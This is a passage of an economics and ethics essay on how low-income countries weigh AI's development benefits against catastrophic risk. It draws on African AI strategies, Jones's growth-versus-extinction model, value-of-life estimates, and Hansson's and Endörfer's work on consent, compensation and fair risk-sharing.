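Rwanda's document is a National AI Policy from 2023, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Policy Brief Assessment of Rwanda's potential in AI and innovation* (2026), so a stricter definition of "strategy" could exclude it. Ethiopia could be added as a second country if it returned to the low-income group.

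The study provides very little evidence about what the poorest governments want. It includes speeches from only two low-income countries, Rwanda and Uganda, and strategies from only one. Most African governments have no AI strategy, so Iluobe and Selvan studied the governments most engaged with AI, and they infer that the rest probably pay even less attention to safety. This seems likely, since countries like Sudan and the Central African Republic have more urgent problems than the benefits or dangers of frontier models.

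### Is safety a luxury good?

AI safety may be what economists call a luxury good, something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. A government with too few nurses, teachers and power stations has good reason to spend its money and staff on those before turning to uncertain risks from technology that other countries build. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further, arguing that Africa shouldn't even be talking about AI while people there lack electricity.

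Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit, but they give two replies. The first is that the most important risks for Africa are already present. They include disinformation, misuse of surveillance, job losses and growing dependence on foreign technology. A country that waits until it is rich may by then be committed to systems and rules that are very hard to change.

This reply is convincing about proximate risks and dependence. But African governments already pay some attention to proximate risks. They mostly neglect the possibility of a much larger disaster, which is more uncertain and easier to justify leaving for later. The luxury-good explanation therefore applies best to the risk of a larger disaster, and the reply is least convincing there.

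Their second reply is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity isn't inevitable. Politicians talk about AI very optimistically, and large technology companies influence which problems reach the agenda. Governments may therefore be neglecting safety because others have encouraged them to, not because they have weighed it against hospitals. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure lobbying, and politicians who want growth have their own reasons to be optimistic about AI.

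If safety is a luxury good, richer countries should give it more attention. We can test this roughly with the study's own ratings. The speeches more or less fit the pattern, with South Africa, the richest of the ten, rated medium-high, and Ethiopia and Uganda, among the poorest, rated low. But in the strategies, Rwanda and Ethiopia rate medium-high, while Egypt, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal rate low although they are richer. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter, but Trump's "hoax" remark shows that a very rich country can have a leader who thinks the risks don't deserve attention.

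The World Bank offers another reply in its report's chapter on regulation. If a country adopts AI widely with few safeguards and a large disaster follows, people may stop trusting AI, and adoption could suffer for years. In a Bank survey, about 43% of responding governments in low-income and lower-middle-income countries cited a lack of policies and standards as a key constraint on their own use of AI. On this view, a country needs safety rules to benefit from AI, much as it needs electricity. The argument works well for rules about AI in clinics and tax offices, but it is less clear that Malawi would adopt AI faster if its government gave careful thought to misalignment.

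Governments might also neglect catastrophic risk because they think they can do nothing about it. A finance minister in Lilongwe could believe that frontier AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and still never mention it, because no company would slow down if she did. Iluobe and Selvan make a related point, that even governments that recognise structural risks may struggle to turn concern into policy. If safety is a luxury good, poor countries will take it up as they grow richer, whereas if the problem is a lack of influence, they will take it up when somebody gives them a say.

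### What the public and campaigners think

Governments' enthusiasm seems broadly in line with public opinion. Gillespie and co-authors surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. According to the World Bank, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI and 84% accepted it, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced economies.

But in every country except India, most people also wanted AI regulated. The two views are compatible, since people can trust aeroplanes partly because somebody inspects them. Governments that emphasise development and say little about safety may therefore be reflecting only part of what their citizens think.

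The emerging economies in the survey were countries like Brazil, India and Nigeria, so we can't learn much from it about low-income countries. General questions about trust and regulation also don't measure how long people would wait for a better medical chatbot if waiting made a catastrophe less likely. That choice matters most for comparing delay with danger, and a survey could easily include a question about it.

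Campaigners are more critical of AI than governments or the public are, but they mostly criticise harms that are already visible. In early 2026 Kenyan activists went to the High Court, arguing that the rapid spread of AI without adequate safeguards threatened privacy, equality and freedom of expression. Call-centre workers in the Philippines have objected to AI tools that monitor them and make their work harder. In 2023, during a long drought, people in Uruguay protested against Google's plans for a data centre that would use a lot of water.

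African researchers, including those who want an African AI safety institute, are more likely to raise catastrophic risks. They are well informed, but few in number and often funded from abroad. Neither their concern nor a prime minister's optimism reliably shows what a farmer in Malawi would choose if someone explained both risks to her.

### Whether bystanders have leverage

Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that Global South countries could have more influence over catastrophic risk than most people assume. They say this influence could come from computing power, the workers who label data, developers who adapt open models, and bargaining over international rules. Abungu also co-wrote the 2024 paper on six routes to harm.

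The argument about computing power is that companies need enormous data centres to train frontier models, and some of these will be in the Global South, where host countries could set safety conditions. In 2023 India had a supercomputer that ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity there over ten years.

A host country can have real power, as a case in Chile shows. In 2024 a court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre in an area with a long drought, and Google agreed to redesign it to use air cooling instead of water. But the court was protecting local water, and Google had an easy way to comply. If Chile had demanded a say in which AI models were trained there, Google could have built the data centre somewhere else. Governments compete for these investments, so safety conditions would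 work only if many governments imposed the same ones. Low-income countries have hardly any large data centres to bargain with.

Companies have hired data labellers in Kenya, India and Uganda, which is a low-income country, to provide some of the human judgements that developers use to adjust chatbots. One firm reportedly paid its Kenyan workers $13–16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise wages and taxes in the data-labelling industry, which would protect workers and also make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

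Better pay for labellers may well be justified, but it wouldn't slow AI down. Suppose a company employs 100,000 labellers for 250 days a year at $16 a day. Doubling their wages would add $400 million a year, or about 0.05% of the roughly $775 billion that the World Bank expects the five American companies to invest in 2026. The companies could also move the work to another country or have an AI model do it. Raising its cost could even be counterproductive, because developers use the work partly to make models safer.

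The case for regulating people who adapt open models is better. Abungu and colleagues propose that developers who modify the most advanced open models should have to assess the risks and report them to the government. This requires a capable regulator but no cooperation from foreign companies. Their examples of countries with such a regulator are India and Singapore. In the World Bank's data, 43% of data-protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income ones.

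Countries can also gain leverage by threatening to close their markets to a company, and this has had some effect since 2023. The Philippines got stronger safeguards on Grok within five days of blocking it. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for breaking consumer and privacy laws, and Meta responded that it might leave the country. Meta would lose a lot by leaving, because Nigeria has more than 200 million people. Malawi has about a tenth as many, most of them poorer, so a company could leave without losing much, and any threat to ban it is rather weak.

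### Lessons from medicines and climate change

The best evidence for the leverage argument comes from international negotiations. In the 1990s, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement required members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. HIV was killing huge numbers of people who couldn't afford patented drugs. African governments, with allies such as Brazil and India, asked for a special meeting, and in 2001 WTO members confirmed that a government could license cheaper copies without the patent owner's permission. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import such copies, which the poorest countries needed.

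Climate negotiations are the other main example. At the Paris conference in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich countries make the deepest emissions cuts, and the final agreement recognised that countries have different responsibilities.

Both cases support Abungu and colleagues, but in each, developing countries had something rich countries needed. The WTO works by consensus, so poor countries could hold up decisions others wanted. Indian companies could also make the drugs. India was the world's third-largest emitter, so a climate agreement without it would have been much less useful. The least developed countries produced only about 1% of carbon dioxide emissions, and their influence came mainly from negotiating alongside bigger countries.

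Low-income countries are in a similar position on AI. They can't offer to stop building frontier models, because they don't build any, and nobody is currently negotiating a frontier AI treaty that needs their signature. They would probably have to rely again on India or Brazil, whose interests differ from theirs. India might want fewer limits on frontier AI because it hopes to develop its own.

The campaign for cheaper medicines was also a campaign for access, so it is an encouraging precedent for poor countries that want open models or lower prices. It is less encouraging for those that want rich countries to be more careful. A generic drug company can supply a medicine that the patent owner prices too high, but nobody in Africa can take the precautions that an AI company in California neglects.

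Abungu and colleagues also worried that if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, they might use their influence to support weaker international rules and might relax their own rules on data and labour. To prevent this, the paper recommends including these countries in negotiations from the start and making sure their officials understand the risks as well as the benefits.

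The belief has spread, as the African strategies show, and international institutions have encouraged it. Dunya News reports a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Even at a growth rate of only 1% a year, a century of development would make an economy 2.7 times as large. The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain of about 4% for Sub-Saharan Africa over ten years, under the right conditions. A government that expects the World Bank's result has much more reason to oppose a pause than one that expects the IMF's.

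It is less clear that the belief has made governments push for weaker rules. The Africa Declaration asks for safeguards, and Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines have enforced their laws against foreign technology companies. At the Security Council, Wagner asked for a part in writing the standards, but a government could want that to make them either stricter or looser.

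## How income changes the acceptable level of risk

A simple formula gives the probability of danger at which a regulator should restrict an AI system. In this formula, B is the loss from a false alarm, H is the loss from a missed danger, and p is the probability that a new system is dangerous.

If a regulator restricts the system, people lose B only if it was safe, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. If the regulator releases it, the expected loss is p × H. Restricting is better when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

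p > B / (B + H).

If a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In a country with so few doctors that losing a medical tool to a false alarm does three times as much harm, this threshold rises to about 2.9%. But if the same country also has so few hospital beds that a disaster would do twice as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1.5%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

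H should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If Malawi banned a frontier model on its own, it would lose the model's benefits and still be exposed to a pathogen that someone elsewhere made with it. H would then be close to zero for many dangers, and the formula would justify almost no restrictions by Malawi's government. The government could still reasonably want the company or the American government to restrict the same model.

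The harder problem is that B may be mostly income and H mostly lives, so we need a way to compare them.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the only decision is how long to run AI. Each year it runs, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g, but it also has a probability d of killing everyone.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g in all later years, and it risks losing those years altogether with probability d. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worth it as long as d × v is less than g, so the best time to stop is when

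v = g / d.

Jones estimates that v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption per person, is about 6 in the United States. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left, and consumption per person was about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because another car adds little to their lives compared with another year of living. Once they are rich enough, they therefore have a reason to stop risking catastrophe for further growth.

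The utility function, which relates consumption to wellbeing, determines how quickly v rises. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. Jones sets annual growth, g, at 10% and the annual risk of extinction, d, at 1%, though he says he made up the risk figures. With these values, the country should run AI until v reaches 10, which requires consumption to grow about 55-fold and takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is 67%, so the country accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

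If d is 2%, g/d is 5, which is below 6, so the country should never start using AI. This result is sensitive to the value of v. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which makes an American's remaining 40 years of life worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. With v at 4.5, the same country would run AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk.

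### A country with one fiftieth of the income

Jones notes that people in the poorest countries should be more willing to take such gambles, but he doesn't calculate how much more. The figures for poor countries from here on come from extending his model and are not his own results.

Under logarithmic utility, a country with one fiftieth of American consumption has a v of 6 − ln 50, or about 2.1. If AI also brings it 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it should run AI for 79 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. It would stop at the same standard of living as the rich country, 55 times today's American level, but it accepts more risk because it starts poorer and takes longer to reach that level.

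This assumes that the poor country gets all of the growth. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article about the model, AI could make poorer nations more tolerant of its risks if it greatly raises their living standards. The table shows how much the result depends on pass-through, the share of the rich country's 10% growth that reaches the poor one. The yearly risk is 1% throughout.

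| Pass-through | Growth from AI | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 79 | 55% |
| Half | 5% | 58 | 44% |
| A third | 3.3% | 37 | 31% |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 16 | 15% |
| A fifth | 2% | 0 | 0% |

In this model, the risk a poor country would accept depends on pass-through, the share of AI-driven growth that reaches it. At a pass-through of one third, it would accept about as much risk as the rich country. At one fifth, it would accept none, although the rich country would still want to run AI for 40 years. Poor countries therefore lose more from caution than rich ones do if most of the growth reaches them, but if little does, they share the danger without gaining enough to justify it.

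The World Bank's most optimistic growth scenario implies a pass-through of about a third for developing economies as a group, and the figure for a country like Malawi could easily be lower.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds a similar problem within a single economy, where households that lose out to AI may want to veto it even when it would make the economy richer. Transfers from the owners of AI could persuade them to accept it. These transfers work better the more output grows, because there is more to share while the proportion wasted in sharing it stays the same. No government could collect and pay such transfers between countries.

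### Disasters that kill only some people

Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse. But the assumption lets us use the model for smaller disasters by setting d to the yearly chance of a disaster times the share of people it would kill.

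Suppose AI creates a 10% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 1% of people in a rich country. The expected death rate, d, is then 0.1% a year. If v is 6, AI is worth running there if it adds more than d times v, or 0.6 percentage points, to growth. In a poor country with the same risk but a v of 2.1, the threshold is only 0.21 percentage points.

But in the projection based on the 1918 influenza, people in developing countries were about four times as likely to die as people in rich ones. At that ratio, AI has to add 0.84% to growth in the poor country, more than in the rich one. The poor country needs the larger benefit whenever the disaster would be more than about 2.9 times as deadly there as in the rich country.

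Low pass-through makes the difference much larger. If AI adds 2% to growth in the rich country and a third of that in the poor one, the rich country gets over three times the 0.6% it needs to justify the risk. The poor country gets 0.67% but needs 0.84%, so it should want the AI stopped.

At least for small risks, the model is more useful for deciding whether to start running AI than when to stop. With logarithmic utility, d at 0.1% and growth at 10%, the rich country would run AI for 940 years, by which time its consumption would have grown by a factor of more than 10^40.

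Gill's advice to leave catastrophic risk to rich countries is safer for poor countries when the risk is extinction than when it is a smaller disaster. Rich countries have strong selfish reasons to prevent AI from killing everyone. In his 2025 paper, Jones calculates that an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified even if nobody cares about future generations. Poor countries would also benefit from that spending. They can expect much less protection against a pandemic that would mostly kill people in poor countries, because an American who cares only about Americans would pay too little to prevent one.

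### More curved utility

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough consumption can compensate for almost any risk. Many economists prefer functions that level off. They describe how sharply with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 2 or more, even infinite consumption brings only a limited amount of wellbeing. In Jones's example with a 1% yearly risk, the rich country then accepts far less danger:

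| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

We can't simply apply the more curved utility functions to a poor country. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life becomes v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a share of the American average. For a country at one fiftieth of that average, v is −0.86, which implies that people there would be better off dead. The value is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average. This absurd result would justify exposing poor people to any risk.

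Jones, crediting the economist Sherwin Rosen, gives a good argument that v can't fall below 1. You would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to have it. One way to keep v above 1 is to hold the poor country's v at 2.1 and fit a separate curve to it. With full pass-through, the poor country then accepts 12.7 years of AI and a 12% risk if its risk aversion is 2, or 7 years and a 7% risk if it is 3. That is still about three times as much risk as the rich country accepts, but far less than 55%.

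Whether a country should start depends on g, d and its current v. Its risk aversion affects only when it should stop, so with v at 2.1 and growth of only 2%, the poor country should refuse whatever its level of risk aversion.

### Longer lives instead of more income

AI might also reduce deaths from ordinary causes, which would greatly raise the acceptable risk in Jones's fuller model, where people face the extinction risk once, at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only raises growth to 10%, and 29% if it also halves the death rate. A technology that made consumption infinite overnight but saved no lives would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Years of life are in the same units as the risk of death, so they don't lose their value as people get richer.

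Acceptable risk also depends on pass-through, the share of AI's benefits that reaches a country. If AI's only effect is to cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the model's acceptable risk is 25%. If only a third of that reduction reaches a country, its death rate falls to 0.83% and its acceptable risk is about 8%. A government in a poor country might therefore do better to ask how soon it would get the new medicines than how much AI would add to its growth.

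The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much weight we give to the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if we count all future years equally, a future without extinction has infinite value, and no finite gain can justify losing it. If we discount the future, faster growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later. Neither extreme seems a sensible basis for policy.

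Bostrom also considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He finds it unconvincing, but if it is right, the best date for launching superintelligence is significantly later, because the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. The implication for poor countries is less clear, because they have many young people but many of them would die before 70 without better medicine.

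### Does the value of life really fall this fast?

The figure of 2.1 comes from a formula, and we can compare it with evidence on what people pay for safety. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Together they pay $100,000 to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it from surveys or from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

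*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates that the value of a statistical life averages $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. The value of life is much lower in poorer countries, but v, the value of life relative to consumption, is lower there only if the value of life falls proportionally faster than income.

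The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, a poor person gives up the same share of income for safety as a rich person, and v is the same for both. With logarithmic utility, the average elasticity between our two countries is about 1.27. The last column of the table shows how much growth AI would have to bring the poor country to justify a 1% yearly risk.

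| Income elasticity | v in the poor country | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 35 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6% |
| 1.27 | 2.1 | 2.1% |

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002), an earlier review, put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6. If that held in poor countries, people there would be extraordinarily cautious. At an elasticity of 0.5, and starting from the American value of $10 million, a person who consumes $1,120 a year would pay about $1,400 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which is more than she consumes in a year. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) objects that elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 look nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations.

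Masterman and Viscusi's *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in lower-income ones. This weakens the case that poor people should accept more AI risk. At an elasticity of 1.0, being poorer doesn't change the percentage growth needed to justify a given risk. A poor country that needs 6% growth but gets only 3.3%, a third of the rich country's 10%, should refuse a gamble that the rich country accepts.

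The elasticity seems to rise as income falls, so it may be above 1 in the poorest countries. Researchers have done few good studies there and usually extrapolate from richer places. The existing studies also measure small changes in risk and income, whereas reaching American living standards would involve large changes in both.

### Years of life and years of poverty

Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked directly about large changes in income and lifespan in *For Shorter or Poorer*, a survey of about 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in a given number of years. A drug would let them live longer, but paying for it would leave them in poverty for the rest of their lives or, in another version, halve their household income. The researchers varied the numbers of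 years to find out how much poverty people would accept in exchange for a longer life.

On average, people thought losing a year of life was as bad as spending between one and two years in poverty, with 1.33 as the best single estimate. By that estimate, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of a year out of it. This contradicts the more curved formula, which implies that very poor lives aren't worth living. It also suggests that someone facing a lifetime of poverty should accept up to a 75% chance of being killed by AI if AI would otherwise be certain to end her poverty. If a year in poverty is worth half a year out of it, the figure is 50%.

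These percentages assume that AI would certainly end her poverty, which nobody can promise. The participants were also internet users in middle- and high-income countries, mostly better educated than their neighbours, and many were imagining poverty without living in it. People who have always been poor may rate their lives more highly. The questions also didn't involve any risk of sudden death. But the survey does narrow the range of estimates. When Decerf and colleagues used values of a statistical life to estimate the loss from a year in poverty, they got anything from 4% to 94% of the loss from a year of death.

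### The 1995 dispute over pricing lives

Governments have fought over the use of such values in global policy. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing a report on the costs of global warming. *Global row over value of human life* (Fred Pearce, 1995) describes how a team that included the economist David Pearce had valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a later meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the team's chapter.

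The valuations could affect policy by making it seem cheaper to let warming happen than to prevent it. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner who helped to organise the opposition, pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5–2% of the world's output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. He told The Independent that assigning such low values seemed to endorse "the economics of genocide".

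David Pearce refused to revise the work. He said that a common value might be legitimate but wasn't what the IPCC had asked for, and that averaging the values would barely change the conclusions. But according to Times Higher Education, the summary was later amended to say that valuing all lives equally would have led to the opposite conclusion. The IPCC's next report recommended a single value based on average world income, to treat all human beings as equal, according to IPCC (2007).

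Part of the quarrel came from the phrase "willingness to pay", because the estimates also measured ability to pay. A mother in Malawi who has $100 can't offer more than $100 to protect her child, however much she loves him. The low figure is still useful for choices about her own money. If the government made her buy a bicycle helmet designed to American safety standards, she might have to go without food. But the figure is a bad measure of how much harm her death would do, and a regulator who adds up dollars across countries is using it to measure that harm.

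Meyer also objected that the team assumed poor countries would stay poor, although other IPCC work assumed they would grow. Jones's model avoids this mistake because v rises as AI makes people richer.

Anyone who put dollar values on AI risk would face the same problem. Suppose an AI system might cause the projected influenza pandemic, which kills 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries with 85% of the world's population. The table uses the two values from 1995 to calculate how likely the danger has to be before a regulator should restrict the system. In one case, a false alarm costs rich countries $1 trillion in income. In the other, 10 million people in poor countries die because a false alarm delays a medical breakthrough.

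| Value of a life | False alarm costs $1 trillion | False alarm costs 10 million poor lives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million if rich, $100,000 if poor | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| World average of $310,000 for everyone | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | 1.1% | 13.9% |

Valuing all lives equally makes the regulator much more cautious when caution costs rich people money, but less cautious when caution leads to deaths among poor people. In the second case, the dollar value of a life cancels out, and the threshold for acceptable risk is 10 million divided by 72 million, or about 14%. Anyone who values the lives of disaster victims equally must give the same value to the lives of people who die waiting for a medicine.

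### Inequality within poor countries

The gamble can look good for a country on average and still be bad for some of its people. In a hypothetical country, average consumption is one fiftieth of the American level, and the richest tenth of people account for half of all consumption. AI carries a yearly risk of 1%. It raises the richest tenth's consumption by 8% a year and everybody else's by 1%, so average growth is 4.5%.

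If we use the average, logarithmic utility implies that the country should run AI for 54 years and accept a 42% risk. The richest tenth would want almost the same. The other nine tenths are poorer, so their v is about 1.5, and with only 1% growth they should want no AI. Finance ministers, businesspeople and most of the delegates who speak for poor countries at AI summits belong to the richest tenth.

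## What is owed to people exposed to a risk they did not choose

Nobody would ask the poorer nine tenths of that country whether they accept the gamble. Even if we knew how much risk they would take for a given benefit, we would still need to know who has the right to expose them to that risk and what they could demand in return.

A hypothetical case will help to compare the answers. A company in California releases an AI model that makes it slightly easier to build a dangerous virus. The release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a worldwide pandemic that would kill 1% of people in a low-income country of 20 million, so each person there faces an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. The model also powers a mathematics tutor that a million children in the country use, which costs $5 a pupil.

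Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Here the expected harm in the country is 20 deaths, and the benefit is that a million children would learn mathematics better. The release would probably pass this test, and if Americans gained enough from the model, it would pass even without the tutor.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that adding up risks and benefits ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with ten from letting the gas out. But Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman, because it would be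 unfair to him.

### Consent

On the consent view, a company may expose people to a risk only if they agree to it. This explains what seems wrong with the release, since nobody in the country agreed. Parents who sign their children up for the tutor haven't agreed either, because they would face the same risk of a pandemic whether or not they signed up.

However, nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Hansson points out that if actual consent were necessary, you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, leaving us in "a society of stalemates". Countries could block each other in the same way. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99% chance of approving a release, there would be only a 14% chance that all of them approved it. One refusal would also deny the tutor to every country that wanted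 it.

This is a good objection to giving every country a veto over every technology, but it is less convincing against requiring approval for a few very dangerous activities. Drivers can't ask permission from everyone they might hit, but only a handful of companies release frontier models, and they do so infrequently. Governments could agree that any release above some level of danger needs the approval of, say, two thirds of countries. This procedure would be fairer, but it would not be consent in the strict sense, because the outvoted countries would not have agreed.

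Philosophers have struggled to justify any threshold below which imposing a risk is acceptable. As Hansson reports, Robert Nozick observed that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a theory of rights has no obvious point at which a risk becomes too small to count. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that a right against risk would rule out ordinary life even with a threshold or a duty to compensate. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, hopes to solve these puzzles by rethinking what a risk is. But an imperfect threshold for AI could still be useful, just as speed limits are useful even though governments can't prove that 50 is right and 51 is wrong.

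Another way to avoid stalemate is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that people would not all follow the same rule for choosing under uncertainty. In the extension of Jones's growth model, for example, a poor country that received all of AI's growth would accept a 55% risk of extinction under one assumption about how wellbeing rises with income, but only 7% under another. A company that relied on imagined consent could pick whichever assumption justified the risk it wanted to take.

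Actual consent would usually come from governments, which may not represent their poor. Ministers from the richest tenth might approve a risk that most citizens would refuse, and an autocrat might welcome the model because it helps him read his opponents' messages. An unrepresentative government could also refuse a tutor that poor families badly want. But ignoring governments would leave the decision to the company, which represents these families even less. It seems better to treat a government's decision as evidence of what people want, and to check it by explaining the tutor and the pandemic risk to a representative sample of citizens and asking whether they would accept them.

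### Mutual risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when others may override that right. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever it produces a greater benefit for somebody, because it lets one person suffer for another's gain. Requiring a benefit for the person at risk is too strict, because it would ban cars, since a stranger's driving does not benefit the people it puts at risk.

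People can solve this by exchanging risks, as when we let each other drive nearby. The exchange can also be indirect. I might live beside a factory whose product you use, while you live beside one whose product I use. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

He adds one more condition to rule out a society in which the upper class lives safely while the lower class does the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone benefits from this arrangement, but it is plainly unfair. His final rule is that the system must be equitable as well as beneficial to each person exposed.

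A simple exchange can't justify the Californian company's release, since people in the poor country don't build frontier models that endanger Californians. A broader exchange might, because AI could also help to design vaccines and forecast floods, which might benefit even a farmer who never uses the tutor. But poor countries may get only a small share of the growth, and they would probably suffer more in a severe pandemic. This looks like Hansson's two-class society, so the release probably fails his test even if everyone gains a little.

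A company that fails the test could make the system fairer by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, paying for disease surveillance in poor countries, or bringing them more of the benefits. It wouldn't have to cancel the release, which would also take away the tutor. This is an advantage over the consent view, under which a refusal ends the matter.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it leaves open how large a fair share is and what to compare the person's position with. The farmer may be better off than in a world without AI, but worse off than if the company had tested the model for another six months. The second comparison seems more relevant, because the company could have done the extra testing.

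### Compensation

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim afterwards, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, so if only people's prospects beforehand matter, nobody has a reason to prefer payment afterwards.

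But it would be callous to tell Jeb in hospital that he has already had his 50 cents. Endörfer concludes that compensation should go to those who actually suffer the harm and be large enough to make up for it.

The people in our case face the same one-in-a-million risk. If payment in advance were enough, the company would owe them nothing more, because a free tutor worth $5 is ten times what the airlines would have paid. On Endörfer's view, the company would owe compensation to the victims of a pandemic, but they would be dead and could not receive it.

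Where compensation is impossible, Endörfer would generally forbid an activity that is almost certain to kill someone, unless banning it would cause comparable harm to more people. We let ambulances break traffic rules, for example, because they save more lives than they take. Learning less mathematics isn't comparable to dying, so an AI mathematics tutor can't justify a fatal risk in this way, but an AI tool for designing vaccines might.

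The pandemic also reveals a gap in Endörfer's view, which concerns routine activities such as flying. The strict rule applies only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. It would forbid debris that killed 20 people a year if nothing comparable would be lost by preventing those deaths. Releasing the model also carries 20 expected deaths in the country, but as a 0.01% chance of killing 200,000 people and a 99.99% chance of killing nobody, so the rule might permit it. If anything, the release seems worse, since a country can look after 20 bereaved families much more easily than 200,000.

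### Five arguments for sharing the benefits

People in the poor country might have a claim on the company even if its model put nobody at risk. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models.) It contrasts the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations, with Volvo's 1959 seat belt, which other carmakers could use without paying. The entitlement is to an actual benefit, so a free chatbot would not satisfy it for someone with no phone or electricity.

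One argument rests on human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and people also have rights to food, health and schooling. If a technology is the only way to secure these rights, or the best feasible one, those who control it may have a duty to help when governments don't. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary to secure most of these rights. The duty also falls first on states and ends once people's basic rights are met.

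The argument from beneficence has no such upper limit. If you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. Frontier models are very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the cost is small relative to the possible gain. Once a model exists, letting one more clinic use it can also be cheap, as it was in Nairobi at 4 cents a patient.

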